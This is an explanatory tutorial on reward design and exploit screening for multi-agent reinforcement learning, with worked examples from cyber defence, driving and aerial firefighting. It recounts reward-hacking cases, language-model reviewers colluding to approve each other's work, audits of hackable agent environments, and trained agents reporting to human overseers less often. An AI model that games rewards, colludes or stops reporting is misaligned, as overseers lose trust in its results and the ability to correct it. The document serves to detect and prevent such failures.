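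For each reward and setting, Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents from scratch and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. These are the average scores for PPO. The Yawning Titan figures cover the extended version, with all network sizes and three orders of play (attacker first, defender first and random).

| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
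| All-clear | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Disaster | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Combined | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Per-machine | 6.29 | – | – |
| Complex | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the all-clear and combined rewards did far better than the dense rewards. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents with either reward reached the best possible score of 0.90 (lower is better), meaning they undid every attack immediately. None of the 50 agents with dense rewards did, and their average scores were 12.5 for the per-machine reward and 10.1 for the complex one. The task was much harder under every reward when the order of moves was random. The combined reward still did best with 50 machines, but its average score was 18.

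The dense per-machine reward penalises almost the same quantity that the ground-truth score measures, so a wrong goal doesn't explain its poor results. With ten machines and the attacker moving first, 7 of the 25 agents trained on it reached the best possible score. The reward therefore allowed good behaviour, but most agents probably failed to find it. Training on the dense rewards was also much less stable over time.

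The standard MiniCAGE reward has questionable weights. It deducts 1 point for restoring a machine, as much as for leaving a user's machine compromised for ten steps. Agents trained with this reward restored machines 86 times per episode, mostly in the enterprise subnet, after the attacker had got past the users' machines. Agents trained with the all-clear reward, which has no penalty for restoring, restored machines only 66 times, nearly always in the user subnet.

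The full MiniCAGE results are less favourable to sparse rewards than the averages are. The gap between 1.29 and 1.41 is small, and the sparse rewards did worse in the worst 5% of cases. The attacker also disrupted the operational server 0.03 times per episode against agents with the standard reward, but 0.28 times against the all-clear agents and 2.56 times against the combined ones. The ground-truth score counts every machine equally. An owner who cares mainly about keeping the operational server running would prefer the standard reward, although its agents let the attacker gain control of enterprise machines far more often.

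Additional experiments tested whether positive reward values explained the result. Subtracting 1 from the all-clear reward at every step, so that it was never positive, barely changed the scores when the order of play was fixed. Making the per-machine reward positive didn't bring its scores close to those of the sparse rewards. Larger shifts interfered with the standard version of PPO until the researchers separated two parts of the algorithm. This is another case where a change that preserves the best policy can disrupt learning.

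Bates and colleagues conclude that a sparse reward has to match the goal and occur often during training. The all-clear reward meets both conditions, because each episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns points from the start. The disaster penalty fails the second, because it gives less information as the defender improves. The advantage did not hold with DQN when the defender moved first, where the per-machine reward scored 0.77 and the combined reward 1.25. The study didn't test potential-based shaping, which might have kept the benefits of dense feedback without changing the goal. It is unclear how well that would work when the defender sees only part of the network.

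### Choosing between sparse, potential-based and event rewards

A sensible rule is to start with a sparse reward for the outcome and add to it only if agents rarely earn it early in training. Missions that protect something, such as a clean network or a stable power grid, often suit sparse rewards because they start in the desired state, unlike most missions that have to reach something, such as a delivery or a search. The puzzle results suggest that an initial success rate of 66% is more than enough and 2% can be too low, but they don't show where the threshold lies, and it will vary with the task and the algorithm.

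If success is too rare, the designer should next try potential-based shaping, with potentials between zero and the reward for success and a final potential of zero. The designer should record the unshaped return separately and compare learning with and without the shaping, since a poor potential can slow learning.

Event rewards, which pay a fixed amount when something happens, are best kept for events that the owners value in themselves or for cases where nobody can write a useful potential. The designer then has to check that repeating the event can't be worth more than finishing. Penalties need a similar check. In a grid with lava, Zhou and colleagues randomly chose 1,000 rewards that ranked lava below ordinary ground and ordinary ground below the goal. For 90.5% of them, the resulting policy was inferior to another that reached the goal sooner and avoided lava longer. They proved that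 the following condition prevents this when reaching the lava or the goal ends the task:

$$r_{\text{lava}} < \frac{r_{\text{ground}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}$$

The middle term is the value of wandering forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.9 per step, wandering is worth −9, so an agent that can't easily reach the goal gets a higher return by jumping into lava, which has a penalty of only 1.

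Rewarding an event only once removes the loop but can still cause a detour. Suppose the drone can deliver after five steps, which is worth $10 \times 0.99^5$, or about 9.5. It could instead collect a single waypoint bonus of 1 after two steps and deliver after twelve, for a total of about 9.8, so it takes the longer route. The designer can prevent this by turning the bonus into a potential that is 0 before the drone visits the waypoint, 1 afterwards, and 0 again at the end of the episode. The drone still gets 0.99 when it first reaches the waypoint, but after discounting, the shaping rewards add up to zero by the time it delivers. The detour is now worth about 8.9, so the drone takes the direct route.

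## Screening the domain for features that can be exploited

Whether a reward is safe depends on the domain as well as the formula. Points for hitting targets along a racecourse are harmless if each target disappears permanently when a boat hits it. If the targets reappear, a boat may earn more by staying near them than by finishing the race. The formula is the same in both cases, so reading it won't show whether a boat can exploit the targets.

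Domains borrowed from other projects also need screening, because a published simulator may still be exploitable. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an audit of 1,968 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The audit found that 323 of them, about one in six, were hackable. The rate may be quite different for simulated fleets or power grids.

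### A formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions, such as the one an agent trains on and one that represents what the designer really wants. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

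$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, $\pi'$ is strictly better than $\pi$ under one reward function and strictly worse under the other. The definition refers to a particular domain and set of policies, and changing either can change whether it is met.

Suppose a firefighting aircraft has three possible policies:

| Policy | Training reward | Value for the mission |
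|---|---|---|
| Put out the whole fire | 5 | 5 |
| Keep dousing one patch that reignites | 8 | 2 |
| Patrol near the base | 3 | 3 |

The pair is hackable because moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward from 5 to 8 and lowers the mission value from 5 to 2. If soaked ground in the simulator can't catch fire again, the second policy becomes impossible. The remaining two policies are then in the same order in both columns, so the pair is no longer hackable, even though the reward function hasn't changed.

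Skalse and colleagues' first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers both the set of all policies and the set of all policies within a small margin of the best, so a designer can't rule out hacking by assuming that training will find a good policy.

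Random mixtures of policies help to explain this result. Suppose a flood drone can photograph both of its districts, photograph one or stay at home. These policies earn rewards of 10, 0 and 0, and are worth 10, 5 and 0 to the councils. Reward and value to the councils don't rank any two of these policies in opposite orders. But a drone that photographs both districts in a random 10% of episodes and otherwise stays at home averages 1 on both scales. This mixture earns more reward than photographing one district (1 against 0) but is worth less to the councils (1 against 5), so the reward function and the councils' valuation are a hackable pair.

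The second theorem is more encouraging, because a finite set of policies always has some unhackable reward function that differs meaningfully from the original. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a missing condition, which excludes sets of policies that differ from one another in only one respect. Skalse and colleagues illustrate the finite case with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but a reward for only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much.

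Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. The drone's reward is hackable under it, but training would probably still come to favour photographing both districts, which is what the councils want. Hackable rewards don't always lead to hacking either. In experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings. The theorems mainly give designers a reason to look for changes to the domain that rule out the harmful policies, since almost no imperfect reward is safe for every policy.

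### How simulator errors can reverse a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends this theory from wrong rewards to wrong simulators. Two transition functions, such as the simulator's and the real world's, are *exploitable* if, under the same reward, some policy $\pi$ is better than another policy $\pi'$ with one function and worse with the other. The paper proves a counterpart to the first theorem: on the same kind of large policy set, any two transition functions are exploitable unless they rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. It found no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets.

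Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also limits how large they can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next state, for any state and action. Let $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks, and suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. The simulator and the real world can't both prefer opposite policies by more than

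$$\varepsilon = h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\,\delta}.$$

With an error of 1% and a discount factor of 0.9, $h$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.8, out of a maximum possible return of 10. If the discount factor rises to 0.99, $h$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is about 50, out of a maximum of 100. A simulator that is accurate enough for short missions may therefore be badly misleading for long ones. A designer can use the formula as a warning but not as a forecast, because it gives worst cases and assumes a finite domain that the agent can observe completely, which few systems of systems offer.

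### Preparing the screen

The designer starts the screen by listing every event that changes a reward, every sensor or log the reward depends on, every way an episode can end, and every owner whose system the agents can affect. Someone who operates the real systems should help, because a simulator's developer may not notice that it allows something impossible in those systems.

For each suspicious feature, the designer writes a short script to exploit it. If the script earns more training reward than competent ordinary behaviour but does worse on the mission, the designer has found a loophole without training an agent. If the script doesn't earn more reward, the feature is less likely to be a loophole, but a learning agent may still exploit it more skilfully than the script did.

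### Rewarded events that can happen again

The best-known loophole of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gave points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, point out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle with a different layout of targets or without the lagoon.

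For each rewarded event, the designer should ask what has to happen before it can occur again. In CoastRunners, the game reset the targets. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork based on a strategy game, the reward counted damage to enemy shields as well as to health, and some enemies' shields recovered over time. The agents learned to leave those enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and attack again.

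Agents can sometimes earn more by repeating a rewarded event than by finishing the task. Suppose an enemy has 40 shield points and 40 health points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward, so destroying the enemy at once earns 80. If its shield recovers in 20 steps, agents that attack only the shield can earn about 400 in 200 steps and still destroy the enemy at the end. The designer can look for such cycles by scripting the shortest one and running it for a whole episode. A good fix is to reward the net change, as potential-based shaping does, by deducting points when the shield recovers. The designer can also reward the event only once or stop it from resetting.

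In a system of systems, an agent may be able to earn the same reward repeatedly because another owner's agent resets the conditions for it. For example, if a repair crew's agent earns a point for each power line it restores, it can earn points indefinitely from a line that a grid agent keeps overloading. Tracing each cycle across every system involved helps to find these loops.

An agent can also collect rewards repeatedly from an event that looks new each time. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for unfamiliar screens in Pokémon Red. It stopped exploring when it reached a spot where animated water and flowers kept changing the picture. Raising the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar solved the problem. A flood drone with a similar reward might hover over moving water.

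### Measurements that agents can influence

An agent can sometimes change a measurement without changing what it is meant to measure. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched a simulated robot hand and judged how well it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

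Similarly, a network defender penalized for every security alert could increase its reward by switching off a detector. To test for this, the designer holds the true state fixed in the simulator and changes only the sensor or report, for example by covering a camera, disabling a log or delaying a message. If the reward improves, agents have a reason to interfere with the measurement.

Designers should choose deliberately how to score missing data. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing AI agents, gives a score of zero when a record is missing or corrupt. This is safe where good performance earns a positive score. Where every reward is a penalty, zero is the best possible score, so designers should give missing data the worst possible score instead.

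The usual fix is a second measurement that the agent can't reach. In simulation, the reward can often come directly from the true state, but the agent's inputs shouldn't. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) collects advice from 25 specialists, who repeatedly warned about "magic" observations, such as an exact list of the machines an attacker controls. No real defender has such a list, so a policy that relies on it won't transfer to a real network.

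### Stopping rules that cut off penalties

An agent can avoid later penalties by ending the episode, like jumping into lava to escape a penalty for every step. Similarly, an aircraft that loses a point for each step the fire burns may do better to crash, if a crash ends the episode. The designer can find such cases by scripting every possible ending at the earliest step it can occur. In the aircraft example, the crash penalty should include the points that would have been lost over the remaining steps, or the simulation should continue without that aircraft.

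Time limits can also hide harmful consequences. If an episode ends at nightfall, a fleet loses no reward by emptying the reservoir just before dark, although it will need the water the next morning. Hicks and colleagues warn that a fixed limit biases agents towards short-term wins, while a patient attacker may enter a network months or years before attacking. The designer can quickly check for such problems by running the simulation past the limit under a simple fixed policy. The designer can then penalise agents for leaving the system in a bad state, or lengthen the episodes.

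Removing a stopping rule has its own risks, because it enlarges the set of possible policies. Simulators of walking robots often restart when the robot's torso drops too low. Dharna and colleagues describe researchers who removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. The researchers had thought that contact times near zero were impossible, but the simulated robot fell over at once and pushed itself along with its hips, its feet hardly touching the ground. The designer should therefore repeat the screen after relaxing a stopping rule.

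### Events hidden between time steps

A simulator computes rewards at intervals, so agents may be able to do harm in between. Suppose a microgrid is penalised if its average draw over 15 minutes exceeds 100 kilowatts. If it draws 200 kilowatts for 5 minutes and 20 for the other 10, its average is 80, so it can overload the transformer without being penalised. The cyber-defence simulators in which an attacker could gain and lose a machine within one step had the same weakness.

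Simulators can also misrepresent the order and duration of actions. Hicks and colleagues note that many simulators let attacker and defender take turns, whereas real attackers, defenders and users act at the same time. Scanning or restoring a machine may take seconds or many minutes, but a simulator often treats each as one step. An agent may then learn to rely on instant repairs, which are impossible in the real system.

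To check for these problems, the designer can run the same scripted behaviour with a shorter time step, different turn orders and realistic delays, adjusting the discount factor to keep the discount per minute the same. If the reward or the ranking of policies changes much, the time model needs revision. The designer can close the microgrid's loophole by logging every event within a step and basing the penalty on the worst moment instead of the average. If agents must still act in turns, randomising the order at least prevents them from relying on a particular one.

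### Costs that no reward includes

An agent can harm people or systems that the simulator leaves out. Hicks and colleagues warn that if a cyber-defence simulator has no ordinary users, the defender may learn to protect the network in ways that severely disrupt normal traffic. In the extreme, it could disconnect every machine. Harm can also occur outside the simulated area, like the burned ground outside the firefighting fleet's region.

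Agents can also exploit the lack of a boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe an early version of a hide-and-seek simulation in which the playing area had none. The hiding agents picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, staying out of sight behind it. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for going too far outside it.

A table makes it easier to spot harms that the reward leaves out. For each resource that the agents can use or damage, the designer lists who is harmed and which reward accounts for that harm. Where no reward is listed, a script then causes as much of the harm as possible, for example by disconnecting all the users. If the training reward doesn't fall, it is missing a penalty for that harm.

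If an affected party is missing from the simulation, designers can add it and include its losses in the reward. When the losses fall on another owner's system, a toll or an agreed limit on the shared resource may be more realistic. Reporting that owner's results separately will show whether the toll or limit works.

### Joint behaviour that no single agent can produce

Two agents may be able to earn rewards together without helping the mission. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents reviewed each other's work. Each earned 10 points for correctly judging whether the other had done its task correctly, so accepting usually maximised the reward, whether or not the reviewer had made the required checks. In some runs, a reviewer lost 10 points for accepting work without the complete log. A designer can use the same kind of penalty wherever agents approve each other's requests.

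Rewards that depend on differences between agents can lead to another kind of collusion. Dharna and colleagues describe PAIRED, a method that trains one agent to create challenges for two others. The creator and one of those two agents receive more reward when that agent outscores the other. In a robotics version, the creator controlled forces on the two agents' joints, and it appeared to tell them apart and push much harder on the one whose failure increased the creator's reward. The researchers never fully established how it distinguished them. Hiding the agents' identities might have helped, but constituent systems usually need to know which systems they are interacting with.

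A small exhaustive search can find some of the exchanges that pairs of agents could exploit, by flagging any sequence of actions that raises both agents' rewards without improving the system-level measure. With 20 agents and ten actions each, there are 190 pairs and 100 joint actions per pair, or 19,000 combinations to try from each starting state. Finding loops, such as two agents handing a sector back and forth, requires two-step sequences, of which there are 1.9 million per starting state. The search will miss schemes that need more agents or more steps. The most reliable fix is to reward an exchange's effect on the mission instead of the exchange itself, for instance with difference rewards.

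Joint failures can also occur when nobody gains. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace them to a mismatch between specifications. If $F^*$ is the requirement for the whole system and $\hat F_i$ is the requirement that the designer gives agent $i$, *emergence* in their sense is behaviour that satisfies all the local requirements but violates $F^*$. It is possible because the combined local requirements only approximate the global one:

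$$\hat F_1 \wedge \hat F_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat F_N \neq F^*$$

Altmann and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of agents on a grid. Each agent lost 1 point per step and earned 50 for reaching a target. The agents learned or planned separately and met only in the final test, much like products from different vendors. In one task, both agents had to pass through the same doorway in opposite directions. They arrived at the same moment and blocked each other until the 30-step limit. In the other task, one agent followed the other from coin to coin and always arrived too late to collect anything. Of 20 random coin arrangements tested, 15 produced similar behaviour.

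These failures follow from how the designer set up the rewards and observations, but they aren't reward hacking, because the blocked agents lose points and never reach their targets. A test that puts separately developed agents together will reveal them. Sending one of the learning agents on a short detour cleared the doorway, and both then reached their targets in 13 steps on average. That fix was specific to the layout, and training worked in only six of ten attempts. A general rule about which agent goes first would probably carry over better to other doorways.

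*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts failures among several agents into five types. The examples in the last column apply these types to firefighting fleets.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Actions that are harmless separately push the system past a threshold together | Five fleets each take 25 loads from a reservoir that fails after 100 |
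| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals waste resources competing with each other | Two fleets keep outbidding each other for filling slots and run short of money for fuel |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent takes advantage of another's predictable behaviour | A fleet times its maintenance to drive up what the coordinator pays for aircraft |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | A fleet reports a fire that doesn't exist to attract spare water |
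| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a computer that the agent relies on and changes its reward, data or output | A contractor that runs the data link changes which drops count as successful |

Some of these failures have happened outside the laboratory. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Enron legally influenced electricity prices by strategically scheduling maintenance on power lines or plants, because the market set prices with a known formula. Manheim's types of failure come from toy models and individual cases, so they are useful for suggesting what to look for but don't indicate which failures are most likely.

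Each row suggests its own test. The designer can expose threshold problems by running every agent at its permitted maximum at the same time, and fix them with a shared limit. For the adversarial types, the designer can script one agent to lie, withhold reports or time its actions to its own advantage, then measure how much it gains. Goal co-option is mostly a computer security problem, so the inventory should record who can change each reward calculation and data feed.

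### Simulator errors

Agents will use any physics the simulator allows. In the hide-and-seek simulation, the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" to the hiders' shelter, because agents could move themselves whether or not they were on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of play.

Errors at the interfaces between programs can be harder to notice. In early experiments with the StarCraft challenge, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent program took over the battle. The rewards rose as they would have if the agents had been learning to fight, so the researchers found the error only when they looked at the agents' behaviour. A system of systems has many such interfaces, including handovers to an autopilot or a human operator,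 and the designer should check who gets credit for what happens after each one.

Learned simulators, which predict the next state with a neural network, have errors that nobody programmed. An agent trained in a learned version of the game Doom moved in ways that kept the monsters from ever shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. These movements earned a high score there but wouldn't work in the real game.

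Running random and extreme actions is an easy way to provoke errors. During these runs, the designer can check that water, fuel and energy balance, that nothing leaves the map and that no action succeeds when it should be impossible. Hicks and colleagues also recommend comparing a simple simulator's observations, transitions and rewards with those of a more realistic system. If a bug is hard to fix, the designer can block the action that triggers it, provided the real system can block it too.

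### The screening table

| Feature | Question | Quick test | Usual fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable events | What has to happen before this event can pay again, and who can cause it? | Script the shortest cycle for a whole episode | Pay once or for net change, or stop the reset |
| Influenced measurements | Can an agent change the reading without changing the thing measured? | Hold the true state fixed and disturb the sensor or report | Use an independent measurement and give missing data the worst score |
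| Stopping rules | Which penalties disappear when the episode ends? | Trigger each ending early, then run past the time limit | Charge for the remaining cost or the final state |
| Time steps | What can happen between two reward calculations? | Change the step length, turn order and delays | Log events within each step and charge for the worst moment |
| Omitted costs | Who bears a cost that no reward includes? | Script the greatest harm to that party and watch the reward | Simulate the party, or use a toll or limit |
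| Joint behaviour | Can agents gain together, or fail together, without helping the mission? | Search pairs of agents, run all agents at their limits and add one that lies | Pay for mission effects, share limits and set rules for who goes first |
| Simulator errors | What does the simulator allow that the real world doesn't? | Try random and extreme actions, and compare with a more realistic system | Repair the bug or block the action |

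### What a clean screen does not prove

Passing every row means that the designer and the scripts found no profitable exploit. Skalse and colleagues' first theorem implies that the reward is almost certainly still hackable in the formal sense. *StoreBench* distinguishes between finding that no current model exploits a domain and knowing that no optimiser could profit from doing so. Its developers closed each exploit they found, wrote a test for it and added the exploit to a scripted cheater that replays the full catalogue. After the repairs, the cheater averaged 0.04, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest strategies. This is good evidence about the catalogued exploits but little evidence about any others.

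Training can also bring out problems that a careful screen missed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used hack-seeking agents to screen the training environments for a pair of language models over several rounds. It kept auditing during training because the models could discover shortcuts that the screening had missed, and confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine language-model agents on a shared reward. As training went on, the agents kept refusing harmful actions but reported to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, though their experiments don't isolate the cause. A screen that looks only for exploits that raise reward would probably miss a change like this.

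A screening result applies only to the version of the domain that the designer screened, and owners keep changing their systems. A designer who keeps the exploit scripts can easily rerun them after each change, although a new feature will need new scripts.

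## Checking the written reward by hand, with a worked example

After screening the domain, the designer can check the reward formula using only arithmetic. The designer describes a few possible missions, adds up the reward each would earn, and checks whether the totals rank the missions as the owners would. A reward can fail even if each term looks sensible, because agents learn to maximise the total.

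*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks of this kind and applies them to published reward functions for self-driving cars.

| Check | What the designer looks for |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving instead of an outcome, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| 2. Preference order | Two trajectories that people rank one way and the reward ranks the other way |
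| 3. Risk tolerance | A reward that makes a gamble worthwhile at odds people would refuse |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises their return |
| 5. Missing attributes | Outcomes that people care about but no term measures |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Outcomes that more than one term measures |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | A reward that the designer adjusted until one agent behaved well |
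| 8. Incomplete specification | No record of the full reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rules |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while one that fails any of the last four may have a fault and needs a closer look.

### Comparing two trajectories

A trajectory is the full record of one episode. The designer chooses two trajectories, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, where everyone concerned would prefer $\tau_B$, and estimates the return $G$ of each. The reward passes the check if $G(\tau_B) > G(\tau_A)$. One pair in the wrong order shows that the reward is flawed, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is unless people strongly prefer one of the two.

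Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. One reward they examined, which came with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, gave 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It deducted 2 points for moving entirely into the wrong lane and 0.00002 points for wrecking the car. On a one-kilometre route, a car that moves entirely into the wrong lane and crashes at 60 km/h earns about $500 + 3 - 2 = 501$ points, while the parked car earns 0.

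The designer can do this calculation without specifying every steering movement. Knox and colleagues needed only a route length, a speed, a time limit and a few assumptions about what happens in the crash. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that favored the successful part of the drive.

The same method can compare policies. Suppose a reward function scores each trip by the fraction of the route completed. A taxi service that always drops passengers halfway has the same average return as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues say they would prefer the second service for their own commutes, and most passengers would probably agree, so the fraction completed is a poor measure of progress.

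### Indifference points

Comparing certain outcomes doesn't reveal how much risk a reward tolerates. To find that out, the designer needs three trajectories: a gamble that fails ($\tau_A$), a safe default ($\tau_B$) and a gamble that succeeds ($\tau_C$). At some probability of success $p$, called the *indifference point*, the gamble and the default have the same expected return:

$$G(\tau_B) = p\,G(\tau_C) + (1-p)\,G(\tau_A), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{G(\tau_B)-G(\tau_A)}{G(\tau_C)-G(\tau_A)}$$

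If the chance of success is higher than $p$, the agent does better by gambling. The designer can then ask the owners whether they would accept a failure rate of $1-p$.

One reward in the driving review, for crossing intersections, deducted 0.01 at each step and 10 for a collision, and added 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimated a return of −10.1 for crashing halfway, −1 for waiting until time ran out and 0.8 for a successful crossing. The reward therefore correctly ranks crashing below waiting. But the indifference point is a success probability of $9.1/10.9$, or about 0.83, so crossing is worthwhile even if about one attempt in six ends in a crash. With crossings about 20 metres long and crashes happening halfway, that is roughly one crash every 110 metres.

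If the owners would accept one crash in 10,000 crossings, $p$ must be 0.9999, and the formula requires a return of about −18,000 for a crash. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, limiting them to a fixed range such as −1 to 1. That would make the crash penalty no larger than the reward for success, so the designer also has to check for clipping.

An agent that still crashes often early in training may learn not to move if the crash penalty is very large. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The designer still has to write down the true penalty, since the small one is only a temporary training aid.

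### What the driving review found

The review covered 19 papers published between 2017 and 2020, so its results describe early research, not the self-driving cars now on the road. Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from the people who wrote them. The rewards in nine of those ten papers allowed the comparisons between crashing, parking and arriving.

| Check | Result |
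|---|---|
| Shaping | 13 of 19 papers clearly used it |
| Crashing halfway compared with staying parked | 7 of 9 rewards ranked the crash higher |
| Risk tolerance | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 papers whose researchers described their design process |
| Full specification in the paper | 1 of 10 |

The strictest of the nine rewards made driving worthwhile at one crash per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that is about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American teenagers. One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

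The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail came with a separate statement of the true reward or a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping.

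Trial and error seems to be common outside driving as well. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports a survey in which 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. In a related experiment, experts wrote rewards for a simulated creature that had to find food and water. Most (83%) ranked the states by desirability and set the rewards in that order, without working out what the rewards would add up to. When the food and water were far apart, 53% of the experts had written a reward whose best policy performed poorly. These results are fairly good evidence that even experts need to add up returns.

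### Where the checks are hard to apply

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than the eight checks, but they find the checks difficult to carry out. In particular, they argue that nobody can verify by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest automating validation with software that generates dangerous scenarios.

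The objection applies strongly to the checks for loopholes and missing attributes, which depend on someone thinking of the right behaviour or outcome, but much less to the trajectory comparison. Knox and colleagues found seven faulty rewards with a single pair of trajectories, so a designer can learn a lot without covering the whole domain. Passing the comparison is weaker evidence than failing it, because it covers only the pairs the designer tried.

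In a system of systems, it makes sense to start with pairs that every owner ranks the same way, because a reward that misranks them needs fixing however the owners settle their disagreements.

Researchers have begun to build tools for this work. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches a person's, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) tested it with practitioners designing rewards for a simulated moon lander. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) stresses that the ranking depends on both the reward and the discount factor. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, although nearly all the papers they reviewed used it in training. That omission matters in the next example.

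### A simulated firefighting fleet

The aerial firefighting study by Çetinkaya and colleagues (October 2026) suits a full audit because it gives the complete reward, discount factor, time step and stopping rules. It uses a simulator from the German Aerospace Center to model a fleet of five seaplanes and five electric aircraft that take off vertically. A seaplane carries 1,300 kilograms of water and flies for seven hours, but it needs a long stretch of open water to refill. An electric aircraft carries 360 kilograms and flies for 27 minutes, but it can refill from ponds and small reservoirs closer to the fire.

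Every ten minutes, a single learning coordinator gives each aircraft in the fleet one of 17 tactics, such as protecting urban areas or building a line around the fire. The aircraft then chooses its target according to fixed priorities for its type. An episode ends when the fleet contains the fire, when the fire crosses the edge of the ten-kilometre-square region, or after 24 hours (144 steps).

The measure of effectiveness at step $t$ is

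$$M_t = 1 - 0.25\left(\frac{A_t}{A_{\max}} + \frac{K_t}{K_{\max}} + \frac{E_t}{E_{\max}} + \frac{D_t}{D_{\max}}\right) - O_t$$

where $A_t$ is the area burnt so far, $K_t$ is the cost of that area, $E_t$ is the resulting carbon dioxide emissions and $D_t$ is the number of deaths. Each maximum is the most damage possible in the region, so $D_{\max}$ is the region's whole population. The last term, $O_t$, is 1 if the fire has escaped the region and 0 otherwise. The coordinator's reward is the change in effectiveness at each step,

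$$r_t = M_t - M_{t-1},$$

and training maximises the sum of these rewards with a discount factor of 0.99.

### How well the coordinators performed

Çetinkaya and colleagues trained one coordinator on fires in Palisades, a coastal town in California, one on fires in a harder, hypothetical Pyrenees scenario, and one on both at once. Each had 150,000 training episodes. They then tested every coordinator on the same 1,000 fires in each scenario, along with a third scenario, the Greek island of Salamis, that none of the coordinators had trained on. These are the average values of effectiveness (higher is better):

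| Policy | Palisades | Pyrenees | Salamis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Palisades | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Trained on Pyrenees | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Fixed rule for each aircraft type | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

Training transferred from the hard scenario to the easier ones but not the other way round. On Salamis, the coordinator trained on Palisades did worse than random tactics. Çetinkaya and colleagues suggest that Palisades was too easy for the coordinator to learn good tactics, since even random tactics kept 87.9% of its fires inside the region. In the Pyrenees, the fleet was too small for most fires, and the coordinator trained there kept only 15.5% of all fires inside the region, compared with 5.5% for random tactics.

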